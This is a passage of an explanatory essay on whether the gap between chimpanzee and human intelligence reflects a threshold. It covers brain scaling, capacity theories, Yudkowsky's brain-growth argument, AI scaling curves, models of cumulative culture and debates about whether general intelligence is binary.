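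Larger brains also need disproportionately more wiring. Hofman reports that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. He expects it to fill half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, and argues that beyond about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human size, further growth would make a brain less efficient.

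Researchers disagree most about the prefrontal cortex, which people need for planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old measurement that puts it at nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. In *The prefrontal cortex*, Levy (2023) finds that monkeys share most of its functions, but that its foremost part expanded greatly in humans. He links this expansion to a larger working memory, a better ability to connect distant facts and a greater capacity for abstraction. The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi see the human expansion more as the continuation of a trend, because they think the front of the brain was already growing faster than the rest in an ancestor we share with other apes.

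### More capacity instead of a new faculty

Cantlon and Piantadosi build a general explanation of human intelligence on this continuity in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They argue that a genetic increase in this capacity was enough to produce language, mathematics, complex tools and an understanding of other minds. Rival theories each attribute human intelligence to a different single ability, such as grammar or social reasoning, so at most one of them can be right.

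The proposal's central idea is that a small increase in the number of items a learner can hold in mind can look like a new mental ability. For example, a learner who can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB gets as far as ABA, which does not show that AB repeats. A learner who can hold four sees AB twice and can extract the rule, then apply it to CDCD or to a sequence of any length. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also require holding four items at once.

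Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program able to generate a given sequence. If that program is shorter than the sequence, there is a pattern to learn. Otherwise, even a perfect learner can only memorise the sequence. The model generally found no shorter program for short sequences, but it began to find patterns once it could use more than four or five items.

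This would be a real threshold, since holding one extra item in memory makes a whole class of rules possible. But language models work on thousands of words at a time, so if this is what separated humans from other apes, AI passed the threshold long ago.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem from computer science, but it is less helpful to them. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of its input's length, it can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states. It could not check, for example, that a string of any length has as many As as Bs. This is a sharp boundary, but it concerns how memory grows with input length. Ape and human brains both have a fixed, finite memory, so the theorem does not put them on opposite sides of the boundary.

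The evidence from animals consists largely of differences in speed and quantity on simple tasks:

- **Finding the odd one out.** Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy at picking the odd object of three, and monkeys 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96.
- **Remembering pictures.** People can learn more than 2,500 images in about five hours. Baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.
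- **Combining words.** A bonobo and a child learned to communicate with the same keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

A general difference in capacity would explain why children learn odd-one-out puzzles with wooden blocks faster, whereas a special faculty for social life or grammar would not, because the puzzles have little to do with either. It would also explain why toddlers and chimpanzees do equally well on physical tasks if, as Cantlon and Piantadosi think, children's capacity pulls ahead only from about age three. A general difference fits less well with the finding that toddlers are much better at copying.

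Summing up the theory in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right that humans and other primates differ in degree, but that in cognition these differences lead to differences in kind.

### Doubts about the capacity account

Children of five or six bring years of language, games and instruction to a test, while an ape has to work out what the experimenter wants from the rewards alone. Some of the difference in learning speed may therefore reflect experience rather than capacity. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) investigates this problem for the related theory that only humans remember the order of events accurately.

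Earlier tests had used arbitrary sequences, such as a blue screen followed by a yellow one, and bonobos had failed to tell such pairs apart in 2,400 trials. Reindl and colleagues used a task in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped a balled-up paper towel and a reward into an opaque tube above a box. The towel stopped the reward from falling out of reach if it went in first, but otherwise the reward was lost. The participant then chose between the tube and a smaller, certain reward.

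Only one chimpanzee, Masindi, learned to choose correctly, and he took 324 trials, missing the target of 300 that the team had set in advance. Human participants did better when the sequence served a visible physical purpose, and without one children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11. So arbitrary tests probably exaggerate the gap, but the support from apes is thin. Too few chimpanzees finished the version without a physical purpose to allow a comparison, and most of the monkeys failed the training.

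Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that nobody can yet measure information capacity directly across many kinds of task. If researchers infer a species' capacity from how well it learns, they cannot then use capacity to explain the learning. Neuron counts avoid this circularity because they come from anatomy, not behaviour, and they predict how well different species perform on some tests of self-control. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) also ties human cognitive capacity to the absolute size of a primate brain, and describes capacity across mammals as rising linearly with the amount of information a brain can handle. A linear relationship has no threshold, so any jump would have to come from what the extra capacity makes possible.

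### Signs from 40,000 years ago

If greater capacity made humans what they are, it should have left traces once people had it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) looks for such traces in the caves of the Swabian Jura in southwestern Germany, where people carved rows of lines, dots and crosses into tools and ivory figurines between about 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. The study started with 260 of these objects and measured, among other things, how much information each sequence of marks could carry. A varied sequence can carry more than one that repeats a single mark, because the next mark is harder to predict.

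Bentz and Dutkiewicz compared the carvings with protocuneiform, the accounting signs of ancient Mesopotamia that later developed into writing. Computer classifiers separated the Ice Age sequences from modern writing almost perfectly but could not reliably tell them from the earliest protocuneiform, of about 3500 BC. Bentz and Dutkiewicz connect this result with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory and infer that the first hunter-gatherers in central Europe were already able to create a sign system of that complexity.

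The match is weaker evidence of the carvers' ability than it may seem, because both kinds of sequence are short, typically seven or eight signs, and very repetitive. No one knows what the carvings meant, either. The later history of the two kinds of sign matters more for the threshold question. The information density of the carvings stayed roughly level for 10,000 years and then the signs disappeared, while protocuneiform became a full writing system within about 1,000 years, as a growing economy needed more signs and trained scribes. If the carvers had the capacity for writing, something else kept them from developing it.

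### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Why did brains grow at all? Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the growth as evidence about what he calls returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much a mind gains when it has more hardware or better ways of thinking. His argument runs as follows:

1. A brain is expensive. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which the body could otherwise spend on, say, its immune system.
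2. Evolution tends to balance such spending. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour smaller brains until the two were about equal.
3. Now suppose that a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy.
4. If extra thinking is worth little, or extra neurons add little thinking, the best use of the improvement is to save energy. The brain should shrink. An animal that already outwits every deer gains nothing by outwitting them more thoroughly.
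5. In fact, brains in the human line grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
6. So the improvements in algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, and the returns on thinking cannot have been falling steeply.

Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting, because cheaper light is worth using in more places.

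The argument is about the direction of the returns, not their size. Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold figure "tells us very little quantitatively" about how much a larger brain adds when the algorithms stay the same. The growth depended on how much a larger brain improved thinking and how much better thinking increased the number of offspring, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed. It is also hard to know why growth stopped at fourfold. Difficult births might have kept heads from growing further even if larger brains would have been far more capable, though Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

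Yudkowsky thinks the record of human evolution rules out the pessimistic view that steady gains in intelligence require exponential increases in hardware, because humans did not need a hundredfold larger brain. He also argues that a brain 25% larger cannot automatically produce superintelligence, because people's brains already vary by that much. Brain size and measured IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for part of that correlation.

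The weak point is the move from step 5 to step 6, because brains could also grow if energy became easier to get. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other primates. With more energy to spare, a larger brain could have been worth growing even without better algorithms. Extra thinking must still have been useful, or the spare energy would have gone elsewhere, but the growth would no longer show that better algorithms had made a larger brain more valuable.

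### From brains to AI models

AI models have already grown far more than brains did. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the number of parameters grew roughly a thousandfold. That equals about six steps from chimpanzee to human measured by brain weight, ten by cortical neurons, and a little over three by spines. The spine comparison is probably the fairest, because a parameter is more like a connection between neurons than a whole neuron.

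However, parameter counts can overstate how much of a model is in use. Some models send each piece of text through only part of the network, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains, so a large share of their parameters is idle at any moment. Training computation also reflects how much text a model learns from. Rough estimates put its increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at about ten thousandfold, which equals between six and seven successive fourfold increases.

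What a fourfold increase yields depends on the curve. *The Giant Hippocampus* notes that the error of language models falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers add parameters, data and computation. Under a power law, multiplying the size of a system by some factor always multiplies its error by the same fraction, and an exponent sets how large that fraction is. If error is proportional to size raised to the power −*a*, a fourfold increase multiplies it by 4 to the power −*a*. Two invented exponents show the range:

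| | Gentle curve (*a* = 0.1) | Steep curve (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Error left after a fourfold increase | 87% | 25% |
| Error left after a thousandfold increase | 50% | 0.1% |

Neither curve contains a threshold, because a fourfold increase has the same proportional effect at any starting size. A jump can still appear in what the system accomplishes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the system gets 2% of steps wrong. It will finish the task 13% of the time. A fourfold increase in size raises this to 17% on the gentle curve and 61% on the steep one. On the gentle curve, even a thousandfold increase raises it only to 37%.

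We cannot determine which curve applies to brains by comparing chimpanzees and humans. The comparison provides only two points, the brains differ in wiring as well as size, and human achievements include what culture added. Even a reliable exponent for brains would not apply to AI models, which have a different design and learn differently.

AI Impacts also makes the practical objection that developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware if doing so brought outsized gains. For a sudden leap to happen, the opportunity for such gains would have to appear suddenly, for instance because someone found an algorithm that used hardware much better than earlier ones.

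The growth since GPT-2 fits this reply well. Developers found that larger models worked better and spent heavily to build them. In 2013, Yudkowsky worried that a group might get promising results from an AI design and then run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He thought this might raise the feedback factor (*k*), the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes, from below 1 to above 1, so that the process would grow instead of dying out. But this could only happen if a developer had access to a hundred thousand times more computing power than it was using, which is much less likely now that the leading companies compete for computing power.

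The exception AI Impacts allows is harder to dismiss. The more hardware developers already own, the more they could gain at once from an algorithm that makes better use of it. Yudkowsky makes a related point about forecasts based on computing power alone. Better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do, so "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed."

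## How culture accumulates

The first scribes of Mesopotamia inherited a long series of inventions that the Ice Age carvers of the Swabian Jura lacked. This is an example of cumulative culture, in which knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Many anthropologists think cumulative culture explains most of what humans have achieved and chimpanzees have not.

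The kayak keel of West Greenland is a small example of how culture accumulates. When guns reached the region, Inuit hunters could not fire them from a kayak because the boat veered off course before they could aim. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer began to experiment in 1824. He trailed a line behind his boat, which failed, and then fixed a half-submerged board to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Their boards were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and they found that this kept the boat steady enough to shoot from. Over the next 50 years, hunters refined the design into the modern kayak keel.

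Reimer's board combined two things that already existed, a kayak and a ship's rudder. Other people copied and modified it, while his trailing line was lost. Researchers model cumulative culture using the same processes: invention, combination, copying, modification and loss.

### The loop between know-how and genes

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture also changed human biology. Suppose a group knows how to cook a root that is poisonous when raw. Someone slightly better at learning from others is more likely to master the method, eat well and raise children, so genes for better social learning spread. The group's descendants then retain more of what their elders knew and add more to it. This leaves later generations with more to learn, which gives good learners an even bigger advantage. Cooking also breaks food down before it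 is eaten, so the body can manage with a smaller gut and support a larger brain.

If Henrich is right, nobody can neatly divide humans' lead over other animals into a biological part and a cultural part, because each helped produce the other. Human brains may have tripled in size partly because there was more and more worth learning. This feedback also helps explain why farming and science came so late. Genes change slowly, so the early stages would have taken hundreds of thousands of years, but know-how can keep growing after the genes have stopped changing.

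### The arithmetic of copying

Transmission fidelity is the probability *p* that a skill passes from one individual to the next. If everyone who has a skill tries to teach it to one pupil, the skill certainly has a first holder, has a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of holders is therefore 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*).

At a fidelity of 0.90 the chain has 10 holders on average, and at 0.95 it has 20, because the failure rate has halved from 10% to 5%. For a poor copier, the same five-point improvement, from 0.50 to 0.55, lengthens the chain only from 2 holders to 2.2.

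A chain with one pupil per teacher always ends eventually. If each learner instead has a single teacher chosen at random, and picks up a skill the teacher has with probability *p*, theare of the population with the skill is multiplied by *p* every generation. Even when *p* is 0.9, a skill that everyone had at the start survives in only 35% of people after ten generations. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) shows that if each learner tries *n* different teachers, a skill can last indefinitely in a large population as long as *p* × *n* is greater than 1. Someone with a rare skill teaches about *n* learners, so each holder produces about *pn* new ones.

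With two teachers, the dividing line is a fidelity of 0.5. At 0.49 the skill dies out, while at 0.6 it settles at about 56% of the population. In a small population, chance eventually eliminates any skill, but Enquist and colleagues found that a small rise in fidelity can still turn short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones. The dividing line is a true threshold, and a species could cross it by giving its young more adults to learn from, without anyone becoming a better learner.

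Nobody knows the fidelities for apes or early humans. Enquist and colleagues think that even a fidelity of 0.9 is rare in people. Birdsong, one of the most faithful traditions among animals, has an error rate of 15% to 25% per generation, although young birds learn from several tutors. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, sees teaching and language as ways around brains' inability to copy their contents directly to one another, a limit that computers do not have.

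### What Lewis and Laland simulated

A skill that lasts longer gives people more chances to improve it or combine it with something else. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a computer simulation to test whether this is enough to make culture cumulative. They tracked the skills, or traits, of a whole group. Each group began with two of ten basic traits, and at every step one of four things happened:

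- the group invented another basic trait from scratch
- it combined two traits into a new one
- it modified a trait
- it lost a trait, with the less useful ones more likely to go.

The simulation ran for 5,000 steps, with ten groups for each setting. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four events, which always added to 1. They used the loss rate, set between 0.2 and 0.7, as a stand-in for fidelity, since skills that people copy well last longer.

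When more than half of the events were losses, groups had little culture and sometimes none. At a loss rate of 0.5 some culture accumulated, and at 0.4 there was a large jump in the number of traits, their complexity and their usefulness. The loss rate by itself explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30% and modification about 10%, while invention from scratch had no significant effect. (The shares overlap because raising one probability lowers the others.)

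The jump near 0.5 is partly built into the method. With one event per step, a loss rate above 0.5 means the group loses traits more often than it gains them, so it can hardly accumulate anything. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss was still the most important factor. The kind of creativity also mattered. At a loss rate of 0.4, groups that relied mostly on inventing traits from scratch levelled off at no more than about 80 traits, while groups that relied on combining and modifying existing ones reached several hundred and kept growing.

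*Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (2020) casts doubt on the primary importance of faithful copying. In its rival simulation, agents deliberately solve problems and can combine what they know in new ways. Low loss was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to solve harder and harder problems, and higher loss could even help by exposing new combinations. Faithful copying may thus matter most when people improve a technique in small steps.

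### A toy model of the tipping point

A simpler model with invented numbers shows how a smooth rise in fidelity can tip a culture from a stable stock of skills into growth. Suppose that in each generation:

1. The group keeps a share *f* of its skills and loses the rest.
2. Every ten skills it keeps give rise to one new skill, through combination or modification.
3. It also invents five skills from scratch.

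Each existing skill then leaves *f* × 1.1 skills in the next generation. This multiplier works like the feedback factor (*k*). Below 1, the old stock would die out without fresh inventions, so the total settles at the level where inventions just replace losses. Above 1, the stock grows by itself. The tipping point is at *f* = 1/1.1, or about 91%. For groups that start with no skills, the results are:

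| Share of skills kept | Multiplier | Skills after 100 generations | Skills after 200 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.88 | 42 | 42 | Stable at 42 |
| 85% | 0.935 | 77 | 77 | Stable at 77 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 320 | 430 | Stable at 500 |
| 92% | 1.012 | 960 | 4,100 | Grows without limit |
| 95% | 1.045 | 9,000 | 740,000 | Grows without limit |

With a rise from 90% to 92%, the number of skills keeps growing indefinitely instead of levelling off. But people living through the change would not notice anything sudden. After 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, the group just above the tipping point has only three times as many skills as the group just below it. There can therefore be a threshold in the long-run outcome even when change is slow and steady throughout.

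The toy model's result depends mostly on its second assumption, that existing skills lead to new ones. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, support this assumption with their own model. They conclude that copying alone cannot produce exponential growth and that creativity has to build on existing culture. The least realistic part of the toy model is that growth never slows. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* argues that growth can slow because, as knowledge becomes more complex, each generation has to spend more effort learning it before anyone can add to it.

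### Explorers who starved and tools that vanished

Individual intelligence is not always enough for people to work out how to live in a strange place. Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, had two ships, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped it at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived.

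Boyd and colleagues describe how much a hunter had to learn to catch a seal in winter. He had to find the seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that it was still in use, probe its shape with a curved piece of antler and lay a bit of down across the opening. He then stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon had a detachable head on a line of braided sinew. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites another failure, Robert Burke's 1860 expedition into the Australian desert, where neither advanced equipment nor a long time there helped.

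The Franklin case does not isolate the effect of knowledge as an experiment could. Two ships' crews had to find food in a region that Boyd and colleagues call unproductive even for the Arctic, and where the Inuit lived in small groups. The land might not have fed so many men no matter how much they knew.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they stayed in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, so they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams. They remembered that such tools existed but could not make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar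 Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow. For about 40 years, people with human brains and an urgent need had failed to reinvent tools their grandparents had used.

The Tasmanian case is better known but more disputed. Boyd and colleagues report that the Tasmanian toolkit slowly became simpler after the island was cut off from mainland Australia, and that other Pacific islanders lost canoes, pottery or the bow and arrow. Henrich argues that complicated skills degrade in a small population because there are fewer experts to learn from. But a toolkit can also become simpler because people drop tools that are no longer worth the effort, and archaeologists disagree about which happened in Tasmania. Small, isolated populations also tend to live on islands, where food, climate and materials differ, so it is hard to separate the effect of population size on toolkits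 from the effects of these other differences.

Laboratory experiments can isolate cultural accumulation. In a transmission chain, one participant makes something and the next learns from the result, which lets researchers simulate several generations in a few hours. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews chains in which people made paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could teach or talk to each other, and when groups were larger or only partly connected. These results agree with the models, but a paper aeroplane that flies a little further is a much smaller advance than a technology that no single person could have invented.

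### How much individual reasoning contributes

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives individual reasoning a larger role. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour or speed, which change only at the pace of evolution. Humans can model cause and effect and invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, so their prey cannot evolve new defences fast enough. Pinker's example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow, sealed the exits that the smoke revealed and dug where they heard movement. After they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it to make the knot rattle. The others dug where they heard the noise and found the animal.

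Pinker also gives culture a role. He argues that know-how, language and cooperation between unrelated people each made the others more valuable. Know-how is worth more to someone who can trade it, and language makes it easy to share. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. They disagree with Pinker about whether people usually understand why their techniques work.

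Boyd and colleagues present evidence that people often don't understand why their customs work. Fijian women avoid certain kinds of seafood during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different explanations for the taboo. Designs in the laboratory chains can also improve when no participant understands why, as long as people copy the most successful ones.

Boyd and colleagues also argue that copying does not help a population just by saving individuals the effort of finding things out. As copiers multiply, fewer individuals check what works now, and in a changing environment more of the copied information is out of date. Copying spreads until its advantage has disappeared, and the population ends up no better adapted than if nobody had copied. Culture helps a population only if it does something more, such as letting improvements accumulate or letting people copy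 selectively when a problem is too hard to solve alone.

Both sides can cite Reimer's kayak as evidence. He reasoned about a problem and borrowed a solution from another kind of boat, as Pinker would expect, but the version that worked came from an accident and decades of copying. Human reasoning was not enough for the Polar Inuit without the right culture, nor was human culture enough for the apes that people raised with human company and symbols. The threshold argument depends on how much better at reasoning a species had to be before culture could start accumulating, which neither comparison shows.

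### Culture in other animals

Many animals have traditions. Lewis and Laland mention 39 chimpanzee traditions, including forms of tool use and grooming, that are common in some populations and absent from others. Some traditions also improve. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* describes cranes and hoofed mammals that had largely lost their migration routes when people reintroduced them to the wild. The animals gradually regained the routes, which became straighter over the generations.

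Improvement of this kind may require very little thought. When experimenters repeatedly replaced one member of a pair of homing pigeons with a newcomer, the pairs found more efficient routes. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the effect with simulated agents that have no sophisticated communication or reasoning. But a single bird could in principle have found the final route by itself, whereas no single person could have invented a particle accelerator.

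Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting a reward at the blue tab. Of 15 untrained bees that then foraged alongside a demonstrator, five learned the whole sequence without ever receiving that extra reward.

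van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups in a Zambian sanctuary, 66 chimpanzees in all, a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. No chimpanzee managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and within two months 14 others had learned the skill, each after seeing it succeed at least nine times.

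The chimpanzee result counts against the zone of latent solutions hypothesis, which holds that apes do not copy know-how from one another and that each ape instead reinvents behaviour it could have discovered alone. The result also qualifies the very low copying score of the chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested with a human demonstrator. Van Leeuwen and colleagues caution that they have not established exactly what the chimpanzees copied. In both experiments, people supplied the invention. Bees and chimpanzees can evidently acquire a skill they could not discover themselves, but culture accumulates only if someone also keeps making improvements. The skill must also last, and Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, argue that animals do not imitate faithfully enough for imitation to keep a tradition stable over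 generations.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures accumulate but argue that they run into limits and stop developing, while human culture can keep going. Morgan's explanation, in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), is that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. Even making breakfast involves collecting equipment, combining ingredients in order, cooking and serving, each with steps of its own.

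In the toy model, a limit like this would mean that skills stop leading to new ones once they reach a certain complexity. Better copying would then raise the ceiling without removing it. Morgan and Feldman's proposal therefore places part of the explanation in the individual mind, close to Cantlon and Piantadosi's idea that holding more items in memory makes new kinds of rule possible. A limit that applied to other animals but not to humans would also be a difference in kind, which fits the threshold argument. But human culture has been growing quickly for only a few thousand years, so nobody can be sure that it has no ceiling.

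### Why only humans?

Bees and chimpanzees have the beginnings of culture, so if culture explains the gap between humans and other animals, it is puzzling that no other species has built up a culture like ours. One possible explanation is that the early stages bring little benefit, because a brain that can absorb complicated skills uses a lot of energy and is of little use until there are such skills to absorb. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates this problem. When most individuals already learned from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of copying passed 0.85. When most individuals started out learning alone, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be close to perfect. The simulations were designed to make social learning difficult, so the exact figures probably exaggerate the barrier. *The evolution of high-fidelity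 social learning* (2020) adds that rough copying works well when skills are simple and problems are easy, as they are for most animals, which could explain why social learning is common and cumulative culture is rare.

Our ancestors may have crossed the barrier because they had a seed ability, such as slightly better imitation or a longer memory for sequences. This explanation is the closest to the threshold argument, but it is also the hardest to test, because almost any early difference between humans and chimpanzees could have been that ability.

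Hands are a more concrete possible explanation. Pinker notes that our ancestors had grasping hands and walked upright before their brains grew, so any improvement in their ability to imagine a tool could lead to making and carrying one. He also points to meat, which is nourishing but takes cunning to obtain, and to living in groups. But hands explain less of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees' hands are good enough to make and use tools, although chimpanzees don't walk upright with their hands free.

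Humans differ from chimpanzees more clearly in how many teachers are available to each learner. Enquist and colleagues cite a review in which most reports of young primates learning from adults concern infants and their mothers, and they show mathematically that a tradition cannot last if each learner has only one teacher. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that hunter-gatherers gained more teachers by living and cooperating with unrelated adults and moving often between camps, which let skills spread and combine across a wide network. Large numbers alone would not have been enough, since ants live in large colonies and have not developed science.

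Having more teachers helps only if they are willing to share what they know and learners can trust them. An animal that reveals a source of food may lose it to a rival, and one that believes every signal is easy to cheat. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) cites experiments in which great apes did better on some tasks when competing than when cooperating or communicating. This suggests that apes may have some of the intelligence that language needs but little reason to use it to communicate. In Pinker's account, humans solved this problem of trust by trading favours, gossiping about who was reliable and punishing cheats. But those habits required other abilities, including remembering who had done what, so trust may be as much a result of the feedback loop as its starting point.

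None of these factors looks sufficient by itself, and a combination would explain the rarity better. If a species needs free hands, several willing teachers and reasonably faithful copying all at once, many species could have one or two of these and still not accumulate culture. Meeting the last condition could then have been a small change with enormous effects, and it need not have been a change in reasoning.

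Our species was also not quite alone in developing cumulative culture. *Homo erectus* made hand axes that took considerable skill, Neanderthals prepared stone cores by a complex procedure, and Lewis and Laland report that many archaeologists credit *erectus* with cumulative culture. These extinct relatives belonged to the same evolutionary branch as us, so they do not show that cumulative culture develops easily, but they do make the jump from chimpanzee to human look less like a single step.

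## Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

Morgan and Feldman suggest that animal minds run into a limit on goals within goals, while human minds do not. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis makes a related but much bolder argument that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. In his view, humans have it and other animals don't, and he was almost certain that the language models of 2023 didn't either. If he was right, AI still had to cross a threshold of the same kind as the one between chimpanzees and people, and much of what developers had learned from systems below it might not hold for systems above it.

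### Turing-completeness

Ruthenis's main analogy comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a short list of rules and an endless paper tape. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, and its rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it applies next. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other by reading that machine's description from the tape and carrying out its steps. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory.

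A machine that can read its tape but not write on it has only a fixed memory. Like the memory-limited computers in the theorem that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, it cannot compare the numbers of As and Bs in strings of arbitrary length. Once it can write on the tape and has suitable rules, it can make this comparison and compute anything else that any computer can. Further improvements make it faster or easier to program, but do not expand what it can compute in principle.

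Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A table with eight entries describes the whole system.

Ruthenis concludes from this that an important ability can be binary and that a simple design can have it. He also draws an analogy with probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty determine the rules of probability, so anything that reasons correctly has to follow them. He thinks the world may likewise allow only one way to be generally intelligent.

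### From machines to minds

Ruthenis claims that people can model any mathematical object. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can in principle understand everything in it. They can hold only a few items in mind at once, but they work around this limit by grouping details into larger units, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a crowd of traders becomes a market. Pen and paper let them go further. He regards the remaining limits as ones of quantity, not kind.

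When the commenter cfoster0 pressed him on where the threshold lies, Ruthenis distinguished building a model of something from using it. In his view, a universally capable mind needs both a Turing-complete way of building models and a planning algorithm that can work with any model it builds. He uses the term "general intelligence" only for the planning algorithm.

Ruthenis gives the example of noughts and crosses. If you had completely forgotten the game, and someone told you the rules an hour before you played against a machine that moves at random, you would probably win easily. You might play some practice games in your head, but Ruthenis thinks you would first see from the rules that, for instance, the centre square is a good one to take. You would have worked out a strategy from a description, with no trial and error, real or imagined. On his account, an animal learns a concept and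 its use together. It bites an unfamiliar fruit, likes or dislikes the taste, and forms both an idea of the fruit and a rule about eating it. It could not use a concept acquired without such an experience.

cfoster0 asked what the world would look like if no such property existed. Ruthenis answered that it would be full of things people could not make sense of. We might watch octopuses carry out sequences of actions that plainly benefited them and never be able to work out why. In fact, people can always work out in the end what an animal is doing. cfoster0 replied that animals and the universe did start out baffling to us, and that people made sense of them through centuries of pooled observation and better instruments. A long record of success is what both of them would expect, so it does little to settle the argument.

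### Objections from the comments

cfoster0's first objection is that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Ordinary computers cleared it decades ago, and programmers have combined them with planning methods in many ways since, without any great leap in ability.

The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed. It gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of 2 to the power −*n*, so an explanation ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. It then picks the action with the best expected reward across all these programs. AIXI is as general as a planner can be, but no real computer can run it. cfoster0 points out that practical approximations have gained far less from their generality than other systems have gained from ordinary improvements. Ruthenis's own post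 quotes a similar warning that some universal algorithms would need a computer bigger than the universe.

Ruthenis replied that general planning helps only a system that already has a rich model of the world and many useful habits, so small programs would not benefit. This is reasonable, but it implies that much of the benefit comes from the model and the habits, which is close to cfoster0's view that accumulated knowledge matters more than any general strategy.

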